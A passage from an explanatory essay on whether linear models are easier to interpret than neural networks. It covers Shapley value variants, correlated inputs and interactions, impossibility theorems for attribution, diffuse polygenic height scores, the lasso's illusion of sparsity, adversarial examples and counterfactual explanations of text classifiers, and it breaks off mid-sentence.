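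Haufe and colleagues conclude that even a simple model can't be interpreted unambiguously unless we know how its training data came about. They question whether the model in the blood-pressure example "uses" age at all. If a patient gets older, blood pressure and the correction for age both rise, so the score stays the same. But if a clerk types in the wrong age, the score changes. They also describe a hiring model with a weight on a protected attribute such as sex. We can't tell from the weight alone whether the model is using the attribute to predict performance at work or removing the attribute's irrelevant influence from some other input.

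Like the changeable vaccination weight in Lipton's flu model, this is a serious problem for someone who wants to learn about the world from a model. It is much less of a problem for someone who wants to know why the model gave this patient a score of 2, since "3 minus 1" is a complete answer. Either way, a large linear model has the problem as much as a network does. The remedy carries over to some extent, since there are now versions of the pattern for nonlinear models, though a linear model's pattern takes only one matrix multiplication to compute. Haufe and colleagues report that the nonlinear versions have done better in tests on nonlinear data.

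### Faithful to the model or to the data

There are two common ways to calculate a Shapley value when inputs are correlated. The *marginal*, or interventional, method fills in the inputs we have not yet revealed with values from the general population. The *conditional*, or observational, method uses values from people who match the patient on the inputs we have revealed.

For a linear model, the marginal Shapley values equal the contributions even when the inputs are correlated, but the conditional values can be very different. In the blood-pressure example, suppose that the signal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. If we first reveal that blood pressure is 3 units above average, our best guess is that half of the excess is noise, so the expected score is 1.5. Revealing age then raises it to 2. If we first reveal age, the expected score stays at 0,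 and revealing blood pressure then raises it by 2. Averaging over the two orders gives blood pressure 1.75 and age 0.25, whereas the marginal method gives age −1, so the two methods disagree even on the sign of age's contribution.

Conditional Shapley values can also give credit to an input that the model ignores. Suppose the score equals x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with the same spread and a correlation of 0.9. For a person with a value of 2 on both, x₁ gets 1.1 and x₂ gets 0.9. In simulations in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022), the conditional method likewise gave nonzero scores to unused inputs that were correlated with used ones, while the marginal method gave them zero.

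The marginal method has a different drawback, because it combines one patient's blood pressure with other people's ages. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated inputs, where some combinations lie well outside the training data. A linear model has the same weights everywhere, so we at least know how it behaves there, but a network might do almost anything. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider data in which two inputs are always equal. By changing a function only where the inputs differ, they can alter its marginal Shapley values without altering any prediction on real data.

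This can happen in linear models too, since different weights on two identical inputs can give the same predictions and different attributions. But the alternatives follow the simple rule that the two weights must have the same sum.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right method depends on what we want to know. When the goal was to change a model's prediction, marginal Shapley values were a better guide to which inputs to change. When the goal was to find biologically relevant genes, conditional values recovered more of the true inputs from a lasso model. Marginal values also did well when the researchers replaced the lasso with the elastic net, whose penalty tends to share weight among correlated inputs. So correlated inputs can come to share credit during training or during attribution. Dominik Janzing and colleagues argued in 2020 that marginal Shapley values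 are right for explaining a model, because setting one input of a program leaves its other inputs unchanged. This argument seems right to me if the question is why a model gives a particular output.

Statisticians had studied a similar problem for decades under the name of relative importance. In 1980 Lindeman, Merenda and Gold described a method that adds inputs to a regression one at a time, records how much each one raises the share of the target's variance explained, and averages these increases over all possible orders. The result is also a Shapley value, with explained variance in place of a prediction. Ulrike Grömping, who wrote widely used software for the method in the 2000s, compared it with several alternatives. In the blood-pressure example, x₁ alone explains half the variance of the signal, x₂ alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it. The method therefore assigns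 75% to x₁ and 25% to x₂.

| Question | Method | Blood pressure (x₁) | Effect of age (x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the model calculate this score? | Contribution, or marginal Shapley value | +3 | −1 |
| How does learning each value change the score we expect? | Conditional Shapley value | +1.75 | +0.25 |
| Which inputs vary with the model's output? | Pattern | 1 | 0 |
| How much variance does each input help to explain? | Lindeman, Merenda and Gold | 75% | 25% |

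All of these numbers correctly describe a linear model with two inputs, but they answer different questions, and people can mistake the answer to one for the answer to another. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers that had used SHAP or LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. About 42.5% of the papers treated explanations of a model as evidence about the world, for example about what customers want. In simulations where the true relationships were known, correlation between inputs was the main reason the explanations got them wrong, sometimes even when the model predicted well. It is also unclear whether the conditional method helps people in practice, since an audit in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that it made analysts more confident but no more accurate.

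Correlated inputs also make attributions unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when inputs are strongly interchangeable, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete (ordering every pair of inputs). Several models will fit the data about equally well (a "Rashomon set"), and some will rely more on the first of two interchangeable inputs while others rely more on the second, so a faithful ranking must change from one model to the next. Reporting the two inputs as tied avoids this conflict. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the attributions of about 25 retrained models, and they report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

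Their examples are mostly collections of decision trees, but they include the lasso, which may keep one of two correlated inputs and drop the other. So this is another difficulty that networks share with older models, and models with more inputs will usually have more correlated pairs.

### What interactions add

Interactions cause a problem that correlated inputs do not. For example, the sum 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and the product x₁x₂ both equal 1 when both inputs are 1. If the reference value of each input is 0, each input adds 0.5 to the sum whether we reveal it first or second. In the product, the first input we reveal adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each gets 0.5 when averaged over the two orders. The two functions therefore have identical attributions, but if we set one input back to 0, the sum falls to 0.5 and the product falls to 0.

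A third function, max(x₁, x₂), returns the larger of the two inputs and has the same attributions. The first input we reveal adds 1 and the second adds nothing.

| Score | Shapley values at (1, 1) | Score if one input returns to 0 | Effect of each input alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| max(x₁, x₂) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

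If these were rules for approving a loan, the product would require both conditions and the maximum would require only one. An applicant would want to know which rule applied, but couldn't tell from the Shapley values. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that, with two inputs, each input's Shapley value is its own effect plus half of the interaction between them. An interaction of 1 with no individual effects therefore gives the same Shapley values as two individual effects of 0.5 with no interaction.

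The two-unit diabetes network has the same problem. For the patient with two steps of sugar and one of exercise, with the average patient as the reference, the Shapley values are +2.05 for sugar and −0.95 for exercise. They correctly add up to 1.1, the difference between the patient's score of 0.1 and the reference score of −1. But we can't conclude that each step of exercise lowers the score by 0.95, as we could in a linear model. The next step would lower this patient's score by 1.9, while exercise makes no difference to someone with average sugar intake. The figure of 0.95 is halfway between these two effects.

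For each subset of the inputs, we can fix those inputs at the patient's values, let the rest vary, and take the model's average score. Günther and colleagues explain that if a model has d inputs and we already know the patient's score, the marginal Shapley values provide d equations for 2ᵈ − 1 unknown averages. With 20 inputs, that is 20 equations for more than a million unknowns, so the attributions alone cannot determine the averages. A linear model has just as many averages, but they all follow from the weights, the constant and the means. The attributions are enough to recover them only because we already know that the model is linear.

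One remedy is to report the interactions as well. With two inputs this takes one extra number, which is enough to tell the three functions apart, as the table shows. But the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of inputs, and a network can also have interactions among three or more inputs. Even so, most of these interactions might be close to zero in a particular network, in which case the remedy would work fairly well, apart from the time needed to compute them all.

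Another remedy, which *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes, is to give credit to groups of inputs. The paper proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of related inputs. In the product example, we could give the pair a credit of 1 without dividing it. This helps when a few groups mean something to people, but we still have to find those groups.

If an analyst adds x₁x₂ to a linear model as a third input, the attributions at (1, 1) might be 0, 0 and 1, and we would know that the score came from the product. But a network can learn an interaction that nobody has listed, which no linear model on the same inputs can do.

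### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows that attributions can fail at a more basic task. They can fail to tell us whether a small increase in one input would raise a patient's score, or whether the score depends on that input at all near the patient's current value.

Their theorems concern attribution methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference prediction. (This is not what Caraker and colleagues mean by a complete ranking.) A method is *linear* if the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each model. Marginal SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a straight path from the reference to the patient. Since these common methods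 have both properties, Caraker and colleagues must be wrong to describe the result as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

Someone who ignores the attributions and randomly answers "yes" 70% of the time will be right in 70% of the cases where the answer is yes and 30% of the cases where it is no. These two rates add up to 100%, as they would for any other rate of guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a moderately rich class of models, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total across the whole class. This is a worst-case result, so a rule could still do well on the models that people train in practice.

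A single input is enough to illustrate the idea behind the theorems. Let the reference value be 0 and the patient's value be 1. Model A's score is x. Model B's score rises linearly from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.9, then falls linearly, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both scores go from 0 at the reference to 1 at the patient, so a complete method must give the input an attribution of 1 in both models. But a small increase in x from the patient's value raises model A's score and lowers model B's. A model C could have the same two endpoints and be flat near the patient, so an attribution of 1 is compatible with a small increase in x raising the score, lowering it or leaving it unchanged.

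This works only if the class of models includes functions made of several straight pieces, a condition neural networks easily meet. Some reference values must also lie outside the small region we are asking about, because model B's output has to rise elsewhere by as much as it falls near the patient.

Linear models avoid this problem because their scores change at a constant rate with each input. Only one straight line passes through the two endpoints, so if we know that the model is linear, an attribution of 1 over a distance of 1 means that a further increase in x will raise the score at the same rate. This holds however many inputs the model has.

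By the definition used here, this is a difference in kind, but it isn't specific to networks. The counterexamples in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* are sums of functions of one input each, so they contain no interactions. The same objection therefore applies to generalised additive models, though an analyst can answer it by looking at each input's whole curve. That answer isn't available when inputs interact, because no single curve then describes an input's effect.

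The theorems also do not cover conditional Shapley values or the plain gradient, the slope at the patient's own values, which is not complete. The gradient is 1 for model A and −5 for model B, which exactly answers the question about small increases. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that people first decide what they want to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out. For example, to learn whether more exercise would lower a patient's score, we can enter more exercise and run the model again. This works for both networks and linear models. But in a linear model, one list of contributions answers every such question for every patient, whereas a network may need new runs for a new patient or a larger change.

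### How much an attribution can reveal about a model

Günther and colleagues ask more generally how much we learn about a model from an explanation of one prediction. Suppose we know a model's class and its prediction for one patient. Many models in the class would make that prediction. Günther and colleagues call an explanation *informative* if the models that are also consistent with it form a less complex class, where complexity is measured by how well a class can fit random labels. Ruling out a few models isn't enough if the remaining class can fit random labels just as well.

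Gradients are as informative as possible about linear models, since the gradient and one prediction determine the whole model. They are not informative if we know only that the model is differentiable, because we can give a function any slope at the patient by changing it in a tiny region around them. SHAP takes account of the model's behaviour over a much wider area, but it is not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. More surprisingly, it is not informative about additive models whose curves are such trees, even though it reports each curve's contribution exactly. It is informative when the trees have limited depth.

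Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single predictions are useful only if the model is already simple or its developer provides something more, such as a guarantee that the gradient changes slowly near the patient. This guarantee seems like a promising response to the impossibility results, since it is a weaker condition than linearity and still lets people generalise from one patient to similar ones.

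The theorems apply to somebody who sees an explanation and knows little else about the model, like a loan applicant or an outside auditor. Someone who can see every parameter already knows exactly which function the network computes, and lacks only an explanation of why it gives its outputs. So the theorems show that one shortcut, inferring a model's behaviour from a list with one number per input, depends on an assumption that a network doesn't have to satisfy, but they don't show that nobody can explain a network.

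A network might still be close to linear, as Søgaard's remark suggests. Günther and colleagues examine the extreme case where a model's score always stays within a small distance ε of some linear score. They prove that gradients are not informative even then, because the function can have tiny but steep wiggles. Shapley values are more reliable. They are built from differences between average scores, and each average can be off by at most ε, so each marginal Shapley value must lie within 2ε of the corresponding linear contribution. If sugar contributes 1.6 and ε is 0.01, an error of at most 0.02 hardly matters. But if the evidence is spread over thousands of inputs that contribute 0.01 each, the same error is enough to hide any one of them or reverse its sign.

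## Predictions built from many small contributions

A linear model that relies on thousands of inputs is hard to summarise even when its attributions are exact. Suppose a model has 10,000 inputs, each 1 or −1, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. With a reference value of zero, each input contributes 0.01 or −0.01. The absolute sizes of the contributions total 100, but if their signs are as random as coin flips, most of them cancel. The sum of n random signs has a standard deviation of √n, so the net score typically has a magnitude of about 1 (√10,000 × 0.01). A score of exactly 1 comes from 5,050 positive contributions and 4,950 negative ones.

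Suppose a program reports the "top ten reasons" for this score. All the contributions are the same size, so the program has to pick its ten arbitrarily, and it could just as well list ten reasons against a positive score. Any ten contributions come to 0.1, which is 0.1% of the total size of all the contributions, ignoring sign. Comparing the ten reasons with the score of 1 gives 10%, but this is misleading because the same is true of each of the 505 separate groups of ten among the positive contributions. Together those groups add up to 50.5, and the negative contributions take away 49.5. Without the ten reasons the score would have been 0.9, and if all ten had pointed the other way it would have been 0.8. Every item on the list is true, but the score would still be positive in both cases, so it would be wrong to conclude that the decision depended on these ten inputs.

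An output like this is a diffuse effect, in which very many small contributions produce the result and no short list accounts for most of it. The same worry applies to Lipton's diabetes model with a million features. Every weight is visible, and we can accurately say, as with Søgaard's long film review, that slightly more than half of the inputs favoured the decision, but that doesn't identify those inputs.

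A large number of inputs isn't enough to cause the problem. Suppose ten of the 10,000 weights have size 1 and the other 9,990 have size 0.0001. The absolute contributions now total about 11, and the ten large ones make up 91% of that. The remaining inputs could move the score by at most 1 if their contributions all had the same sign, and with random signs they typically move it by 0.01. A list of the ten large contributions is then an almost complete explanation, although the model still has 10,000 inputs.

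### Height and thousands of genetic variants

Scientists studied outcomes with many small causes long before anyone trained a deep network. *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* describes an early twentieth-century dispute about how discrete genes could produce continuous traits such as height. In 1918 the statistician R. A. Fisher showed that they could if many genes each had a small effect. Geneticists now predict height with a polygenic score, which in its basic form is a linear model. It multiplies the number of copies a person has of each genetic variant by a weight and adds up the results.

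The number of variants in these scores has grown with the number of people in the studies. According to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*, the 180 locations in the genome that a consortium had linked to height by 2010 explained about 10% of the variation. *Genes and genomes and unnecessary complexity in precision medicine* reports that about 3,290 variants from a later study of 700,000 people explained 24%. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo et al., 2022) combined data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants independently associated with height. A score made from these variants explained about 40% of the variation among people of European ancestry and between 10% and 20% among other groups.

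| Year of the study | Variants | Variation in height explained | Average per variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 | about 10% | 0.056% |
| 2018 | 3,290 | about 24% | 0.007% |
| 2022 | 12,111 | about 40% | 0.003% |

To see what the last row means for one person, we can assume that all 12,111 variants matter equally and act independently, and that adult heights have a standard deviation of about 6.5 centimetres. Each variant then typically moves the prediction by about 0.37 millimetres. The absolute contributions total about 4.5 metres, but they largely cancel, so the prediction typically differs from the average by about 4 centimetres. Real variants have unequal effects, so a few matter more than this, but nobody could explain a person's predicted height by listing ten of them. When Yengo and colleagues used about 1.1 million variants, whether or not each had a significant association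 of its own, the score explained 45% of the variation.

Two numbers, the heights of a person's parents, can predict height about as well as those million variants. The parents' average height explained about 44% of the variation. "Her parents are tall" is therefore a good short reason to expect a woman to be tall, but it doesn't explain how the polygenic score predicts her height, since the score doesn't use her parents' heights. It also can't explain why she is taller than her sister, whereas the score from the 12,111 variants accounts for about a third of the variation between siblings.

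A better way to shorten the explanation is to group the variants. Yengo and colleagues found that the variants fall into 7,209 segments covering about 21% of the genome and cluster near genes known to cause disorders of skeletal growth. Near one such gene, ACAN, 25 independent variants lie within a short stretch of DNA. Studies with much smaller samples had already found the same broad groups of related genes. An analyst could therefore report exact subtotals by gene or by biological process. But up to 31% of the variants are more than 50,000 DNA letters away from any gene, and Yengo and colleagues say that identifying the responsible genes is still a major bottleneck, so some of the subtotals would have no reliable label.

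Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed in 2017 that complex traits normally arise from diffuse effects. In their "omnigenic" model, a limited number of core genes affect a trait directly, but nearly every gene active in the relevant cells affects it a little, because genes regulate one another in densely connected networks. *Chargaff’s second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions* explains that the other active genes generally outnumber the core genes by 100 to 1 or more, so their combined effect can be far larger than that of the core genes. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, a later study by the model's proponents, reports that even a relatively simple trait such as urate level can depend on a huge number of variants.

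One criticism is that this is not news. A quantitative geneticist interviewed in *Challenges in understanding common disease* says the field had known for many years that complex traits have very many genetic causes. The geneticist adds that this does not rule out effective treatment. Statins lower blood lipids and the risk of heart disease, although the natural variation in both has thousands of small genetic causes. Another criticism is about how widely the small effects are spread across the genome. *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* repeats the claim that most stretches of 100,000 DNA letters seem to contribute to height. Yengo and colleagues found that 7,209 segments, covering about a fifth of the genome, contain nearly all of the effect of common variants. This counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which almost every region matters, but that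 is still far too many segments for a short explanation.

The height studies are good evidence that large linear models in real use can have diffuse effects. They are weaker evidence about the biology, because a polygenic score adds up its inputs by design, even if the genes interact. If Boyle and his colleagues are right, the small effects reach the trait through fewer core genes. A model that used the activity of those genes as intermediate variables might then have a shorter explanation than the sum over variants, if people knew what those variables were.

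### The lasso and the illusion of sparsity

A common remedy for a linear model with too many inputs to read is to retrain it with the lasso. This method, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, chooses the weights that minimise

½ × average squared error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where λ is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have the same scale. If ordinary least squares would give an input a weight of c, the lasso moves that weight towards zero by λ, and sets it to exactly zero if c is smaller than λ in absolute size. Ridge regression, an older method, penalises the squares of the weights instead. It shrinks each weight by the same percentage, so it never removes an input. The difference arises because the squared penalty has almost no slope near zero, while the lasso penalty is equally steep at every size.

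With λ = 0.02, the lasso works very well on the model with ten large weights, shrinking them from 1 to 0.98 and dropping the other 9,990. In the diffuse model, it sets all 10,000 weights to zero, so the model predicts the same thing for everyone. With λ below 0.01, the lasso keeps all 10,000. Real estimates also vary by chance, so an intermediate λ would keep whichever inputs happened to get the largest estimated weights. The result would look like a short explanation of the data, even though the omitted inputs mattered just as much.

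Statisticians call a model dense, as opposed to sparse, if many of its weights differ from zero. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, asked whether economic data favour sparse models when the method doesn't assume the answer. They used a linear model with two adjustable settings, one for the probability that an input has any weight at all and the other for how strongly to shrink the weights that remain. It can deal with an excess of inputs either by dropping them or by giving them all small weights, and the data determine the balance. They tried it on six well-known datasets:

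| What the model predicts | Possible inputs | Observations | What the data favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | About 23% of the inputs, but not clear which |
| Economic growth of countries | 60 | 90 countries | All the inputs |
| Returns of the US stock market over Treasury bills | 16 | 68 years | Little evidence either way |
| Returns of individual US stocks | 144 | about 1.4 million | An intermediate number, but not clear which |
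| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Very few inputs |
| Court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | All the inputs |

Only the murder data were clearly sparse. One input, the square of income, had a 65% probability of being in the model, and nearly all the others had a very low probability. For industrial production, the best models used about 30 of the 130 inputs, but different sets of 30 did about equally well, so the right ones could not be identified from the data, which is the Rashomon set problem again. When Giannone and colleagues tested predictions on new data, models with at most five or ten inputs generally did worse, except on the murder data. Choosing a single small model was typically worse than averaging over many of them.

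They use the term "illusion of sparsity" for the mistaken impression that a few inputs are enough, and they tested how the lasso can create it. In simulations with 100 inputs and 200 observations, the lasso estimated the number of relevant inputs reasonably well only when few were relevant and the outcome was easy to predict. When all 100 were relevant, it greatly underestimated the number. Their own method generally found the right number, but it also tended to find too few when the outcome was very hard to predict. It can find too many if a few relevant inputs are highly correlated with a large set of irrelevant ones, because a combination of the irrelevant inputs can then stand in for the relevant ones.

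We have good reason to call sparsity a property of the data if a method that could have chosen a dense model chooses a sparse one, the sparse model predicts new cases as well as the dense one, and repeated analyses select the same inputs. The murder data come closest to meeting these conditions. If someone has only run a lasso, the short list of inputs may be a product of the penalty. The lasso model itself is still not opaque, because it uses only the inputs on its list, so the list and the weights fully explain its predictions. The illusion is that the outcome in the world also depends on only those inputs. Using a lasso model for its transparency gives up whatever accuracy the missing inputs would have added.

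The datasets have between 16 and 284 possible inputs, which is few by the standards of genetics. They show that a prediction can depend on many inputs even when there aren't thousands available. The murder data had the most possible inputs of the six datasets, and they show that more possible inputs need not produce a denser model. So whether a linear model's explanations are short depends heavily on the data, and we can't infer it from the type of model.

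Sparsity also depends on how we describe the inputs. Giannone and colleagues consider a model that uses only the first principal component, a weighted combination of all the inputs that captures as much of their variation as possible. This model has one input if we count components but many if we count the original variables. They point out that one can always find a transformation after the fact that makes a model sparse. In the extreme case, we could define a new variable equal to the score, but we would learn nothing from the resulting one-item explanation. A shorter list is an improvement only if people can understand the new variables independently of the model.

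A developer can also restrict a network to a few inputs, but this solves less of the problem because even ten inputs can interact in 45 pairs and many larger groups. The lasso penalty may also be hard to use on a network. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) applied it to the first layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits. Even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% error on its training data, and coefficients small enough for successful training brought no benefit. However, they were trying to improve predictions rather than shorten an explanation, and other ways of removing inputs might work better.

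### Tiny changes to every input

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered very slightly so that a model misclassifies them, although a person would still classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to them because the networks are too close to linear, and that a linear model with enough input variables has the same weakness. Researchers had previously suspected that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

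To raise a linear model's score as much as possible without changing any input by more than e, we raise every input with a positive weight by e and lower every input with a negative weight by e. The changes all push in the same direction, so the score rises by

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

In the diffuse model, the absolute weights add up to 100. An e of 0.01, which is 1% of each input's size, therefore moves the score by 0.01 × 100 = 1, as much as the typical score. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and move it by only about 0.01. In the model with ten large weights, the deliberate change moves the score by about 0.11, while the typical score is about 3. The diffuse model is easy to fool and has no short explanation because its score is the sum of many small contributions. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, similarly states that a small change can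 fool a linear classifier if the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, increased its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With changes of the same size on all ten digits, a linear classifier had an error rate of 99.9% and a neural network had an error rate of 89.4%. To attack a network, they treated it as linear near the original picture and moved each pixel according to the sign of its slope. GoogLeNet, a large network that classifies photographs, classified a picture differently after a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

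Networks have a remedy for this that linear models lack, because a network can give two training examples different scores while keeping its score constant around each of them. When Goodfellow and colleagues included adversarial examples in training, the network's error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument leaves out how the score grows. If adding inputs strengthens the attack and raises the score in the same proportion, the model is no easier to fool. They enlarged the pictures of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200, which multiplies the number of inputs by about 50, and trained a linear classifier on each version. Making either classifier misclassify 99% of the digits required an average change of about 0.16 per pixel.

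The two arguments differ in whether they assume that the inputs' contributions mostly cancel out. If the contributions have random signs, the typical score grows with the square root of the number of inputs, while the attack's effect grows in proportion to that number, so a larger model is easier to fool. When a picture is enlarged, each new pixel mostly repeats what its neighbours show, so the score and the attack's effect grow at the same rate. High dimension therefore makes a linear model fragile only when most of its evidence cancels out.

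Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In every picture, the left half is random noise and the right half is either all black or all white. The classifier learns to ignore the left half and to give all 5,000 pixels on the right about the same weight. To change its decision, we have to turn the right half grey, which anyone would notice. Each pixel makes a tiny contribution, so a list of the top ten pixels would be useless, but "the right half is white" is a complete explanation. This explanation works because the contributions all push the decision in the same direction and the pixels form a group that people can recognise.

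They also argue that linear models have a milder version of the weakness than deep networks do. The changes that fool a linear classifier of 3s and 7s are visible and look like the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like noise. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) still described linearity as one of the most widely accepted explanations, but listed these differences among that explanation's limitations.

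There is also direct evidence that networks are not linear enough for the explanation to work as stated. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly where a network switches from one linear formula to another along a straight line through the space of possible pictures. It found many switches even within a small distance of a picture, and more in the direction of Goodfellow's attack than in a random direction. The attack still works, so the slopes are a useful guide to which way to move each pixel, but the simple sum doesn't correctly describe how the network's output changes along the way.

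In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial examples arise partly from the data. They took training pictures, picked a new label for each at random, and altered each picture imperceptibly until a standard network assigned it the new label. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures and their new labels classified ordinary test pictures with good accuracy. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also help predict the labels of ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features because a small change to a picture can reverse them.

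If this is right, some of the evidence a network uses is real but invisible to people. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model unless developers change how they train the model. A linear model can also rely on imperceptible patterns, such as a sum of 10,000 faint signals. In a network, however, the pattern may be a learned feature that someone would first have to find.

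Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues allowed for causes other than non-robust features, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether those features are useful in the way ordinary features are. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular set of weights. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) write that no explanation is widely accepted. They suggest that the main cause may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also attributes attacks to this interference.

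The superposition account adds up small effects much as Goodfellow's does. An attacker slightly activates many features that overlap with a target feature. Each adds almost nothing to the target, but the total can be large. Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and training on adversarial examples reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether robust training reduces superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. The results were consistent with their account but don't show that superposition is the main cause. If they are right, many small contributions explain adversarial examples in networks, but some come from learned features instead of pixels.

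### Whether network predictions are diffuse over their inputs

These attacks can reverse a network's decision by changing every pixel by 0.007, so the network must be sensitive to a great many pixels, but its predictions need not be diffuse. Even in a linear model, a prediction can be sensitive to many inputs and still have few contributions. Suppose the model with 10,000 weights of size 0.01 classifies reviews, and each input is 1 if the review contains a certain word and 0 if it doesn't. A review with 50 different words has only 50 contributions, which together can move the score by at most 0.5. A change of 0.01 in all 10,000 inputs could still move the score by 1.

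*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) notes that researchers have long been able to fool deep networks by changing only a subset of the pixels. A limited number of inputs can therefore be enough to reverse a decision if the attacker can change each one substantially, but this doesn't show that those inputs accounted for most of the original score.

A more direct test would be to calculate feature attributions for many predictions and measure what share of the total absolute attribution comes from the ten largest. To compare types of model, researchers would have to train a network and a linear model on the same inputs and use the same attribution method and reference values for both. Comparing a polygenic score with an image classifier would not be enough, because any difference might come from the data rather than the models.

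Even then, the same result could mean different things, because a sum and a product can have identical Shapley values. Take 1,000 inputs that are all 1, with a reference of 0. A linear model with weights of 0.001 gives each input a Shapley value of 0.001. So does a network whose score is max(0, x₁ + … + x₁₀₀₀ − 999), which equals the product of the inputs when each is 0 or 1. Both predictions look diffuse, since the ten largest attributions make up only 1% of the total. But setting one input to 0 lowers the linear score from 1 to 0.999 and the network's score from 1 to 0, so a network's whole decision can depend on an input with a tiny attribution.

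## How many counterfactual explanations one decision can have

A counterfactual explanation is a set of input changes that would reverse a decision, which a feature attribution may not identify. The explanation is irreducible if no smaller part of that set would be enough, so it contains no unnecessary changes. One decision can still have thousands of irreducible explanations, even when the model only adds up its inputs.

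### Removing words from a document

In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost (2014) developed counterfactual explanations for text classifiers, which can have one input for every word in a large vocabulary. They explain a classification by a minimal set of words whose removal from the document would change the class.

Their main test used 25,706 web pages from a company that helps advertisers keep their ads away from adult content. Half of the pages had such content, and the vocabulary contained 73,730 words. They trained a linear classifier that classified 96.2% of the test pages correctly. Reading its largest weights was a poor way to understand its decisions. A list of the words with the largest weights had to include more than 2,000 words before it could explain even half of the pages the model classified as adult, and "porn" was not among the top 700.

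Their search procedure removes each word in turn and reruns the classifier. If the class changes, that word is an explanation by itself. Otherwise the procedure takes the word whose removal lowered the score most and tries removing each other word along with it. It keeps extending whichever set has lowered the score most, and skips any set that contains an explanation it has already found.

For a linear model, the procedure sorts the document's words by their contributions and removes them from the top until the class changes. No smaller set could work, because removing the top words lowers the score at least as much as removing any other set of the same size. This guarantee doesn't hold for nonlinear models, and finding the smallest change for them can be much harder. Martens and Provost tried to shorten their explanations of a nonlinear model by swapping words in and out. This took up to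 two hours per explanation and saved one word in fewer than 1% of cases.

The table compares the linear classifier with a nonlinear support vector machine trained on the same pages. Each explanation is limited to 30 words.

| | Linear model | Nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pages explained | 84% | 82% |
| Average length of the shortest explanation | 15.1 words | 11.1 words |
| Average number of explanations found | 25 | 28 |
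| Average time to find the first one | 3 seconds | 169 seconds |

The nonlinear model's explanations were slightly shorter. They took longer to find, mostly because the nonlinear model was slower to run. We can't tell from the table which model had more explanations, because the program stopped extending its sets once it had found ten. Martens and Provost also tried the method on news stories and again found that the explanations were short and varied from one document to the next.

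Some pages had no explanation within the limit. On one of them, the evidence was diffuse, with many words each contributing a little, so even the shortest counterfactual explanation was long. The program had to remove about 40 words before the class changed.

A short explanation can still be puzzling. The linear model wrongly classified one page as adult, and removing "searches" and "airline" was enough to correct the error. We know which words were responsible, but not why the training data led the model to treat "airline" as a sign of adult content.

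### Counting the explanations

Suppose a document contains twenty words that each add 1 to a linear score, and the model flags the document if its score is above 15. Removing four words leaves a score of 16, so the document stays flagged. Removing any five leaves 15, which is no longer enough. Every set of five words is therefore an irreducible explanation, and there are 15,504 of them. The number depends on the threshold:

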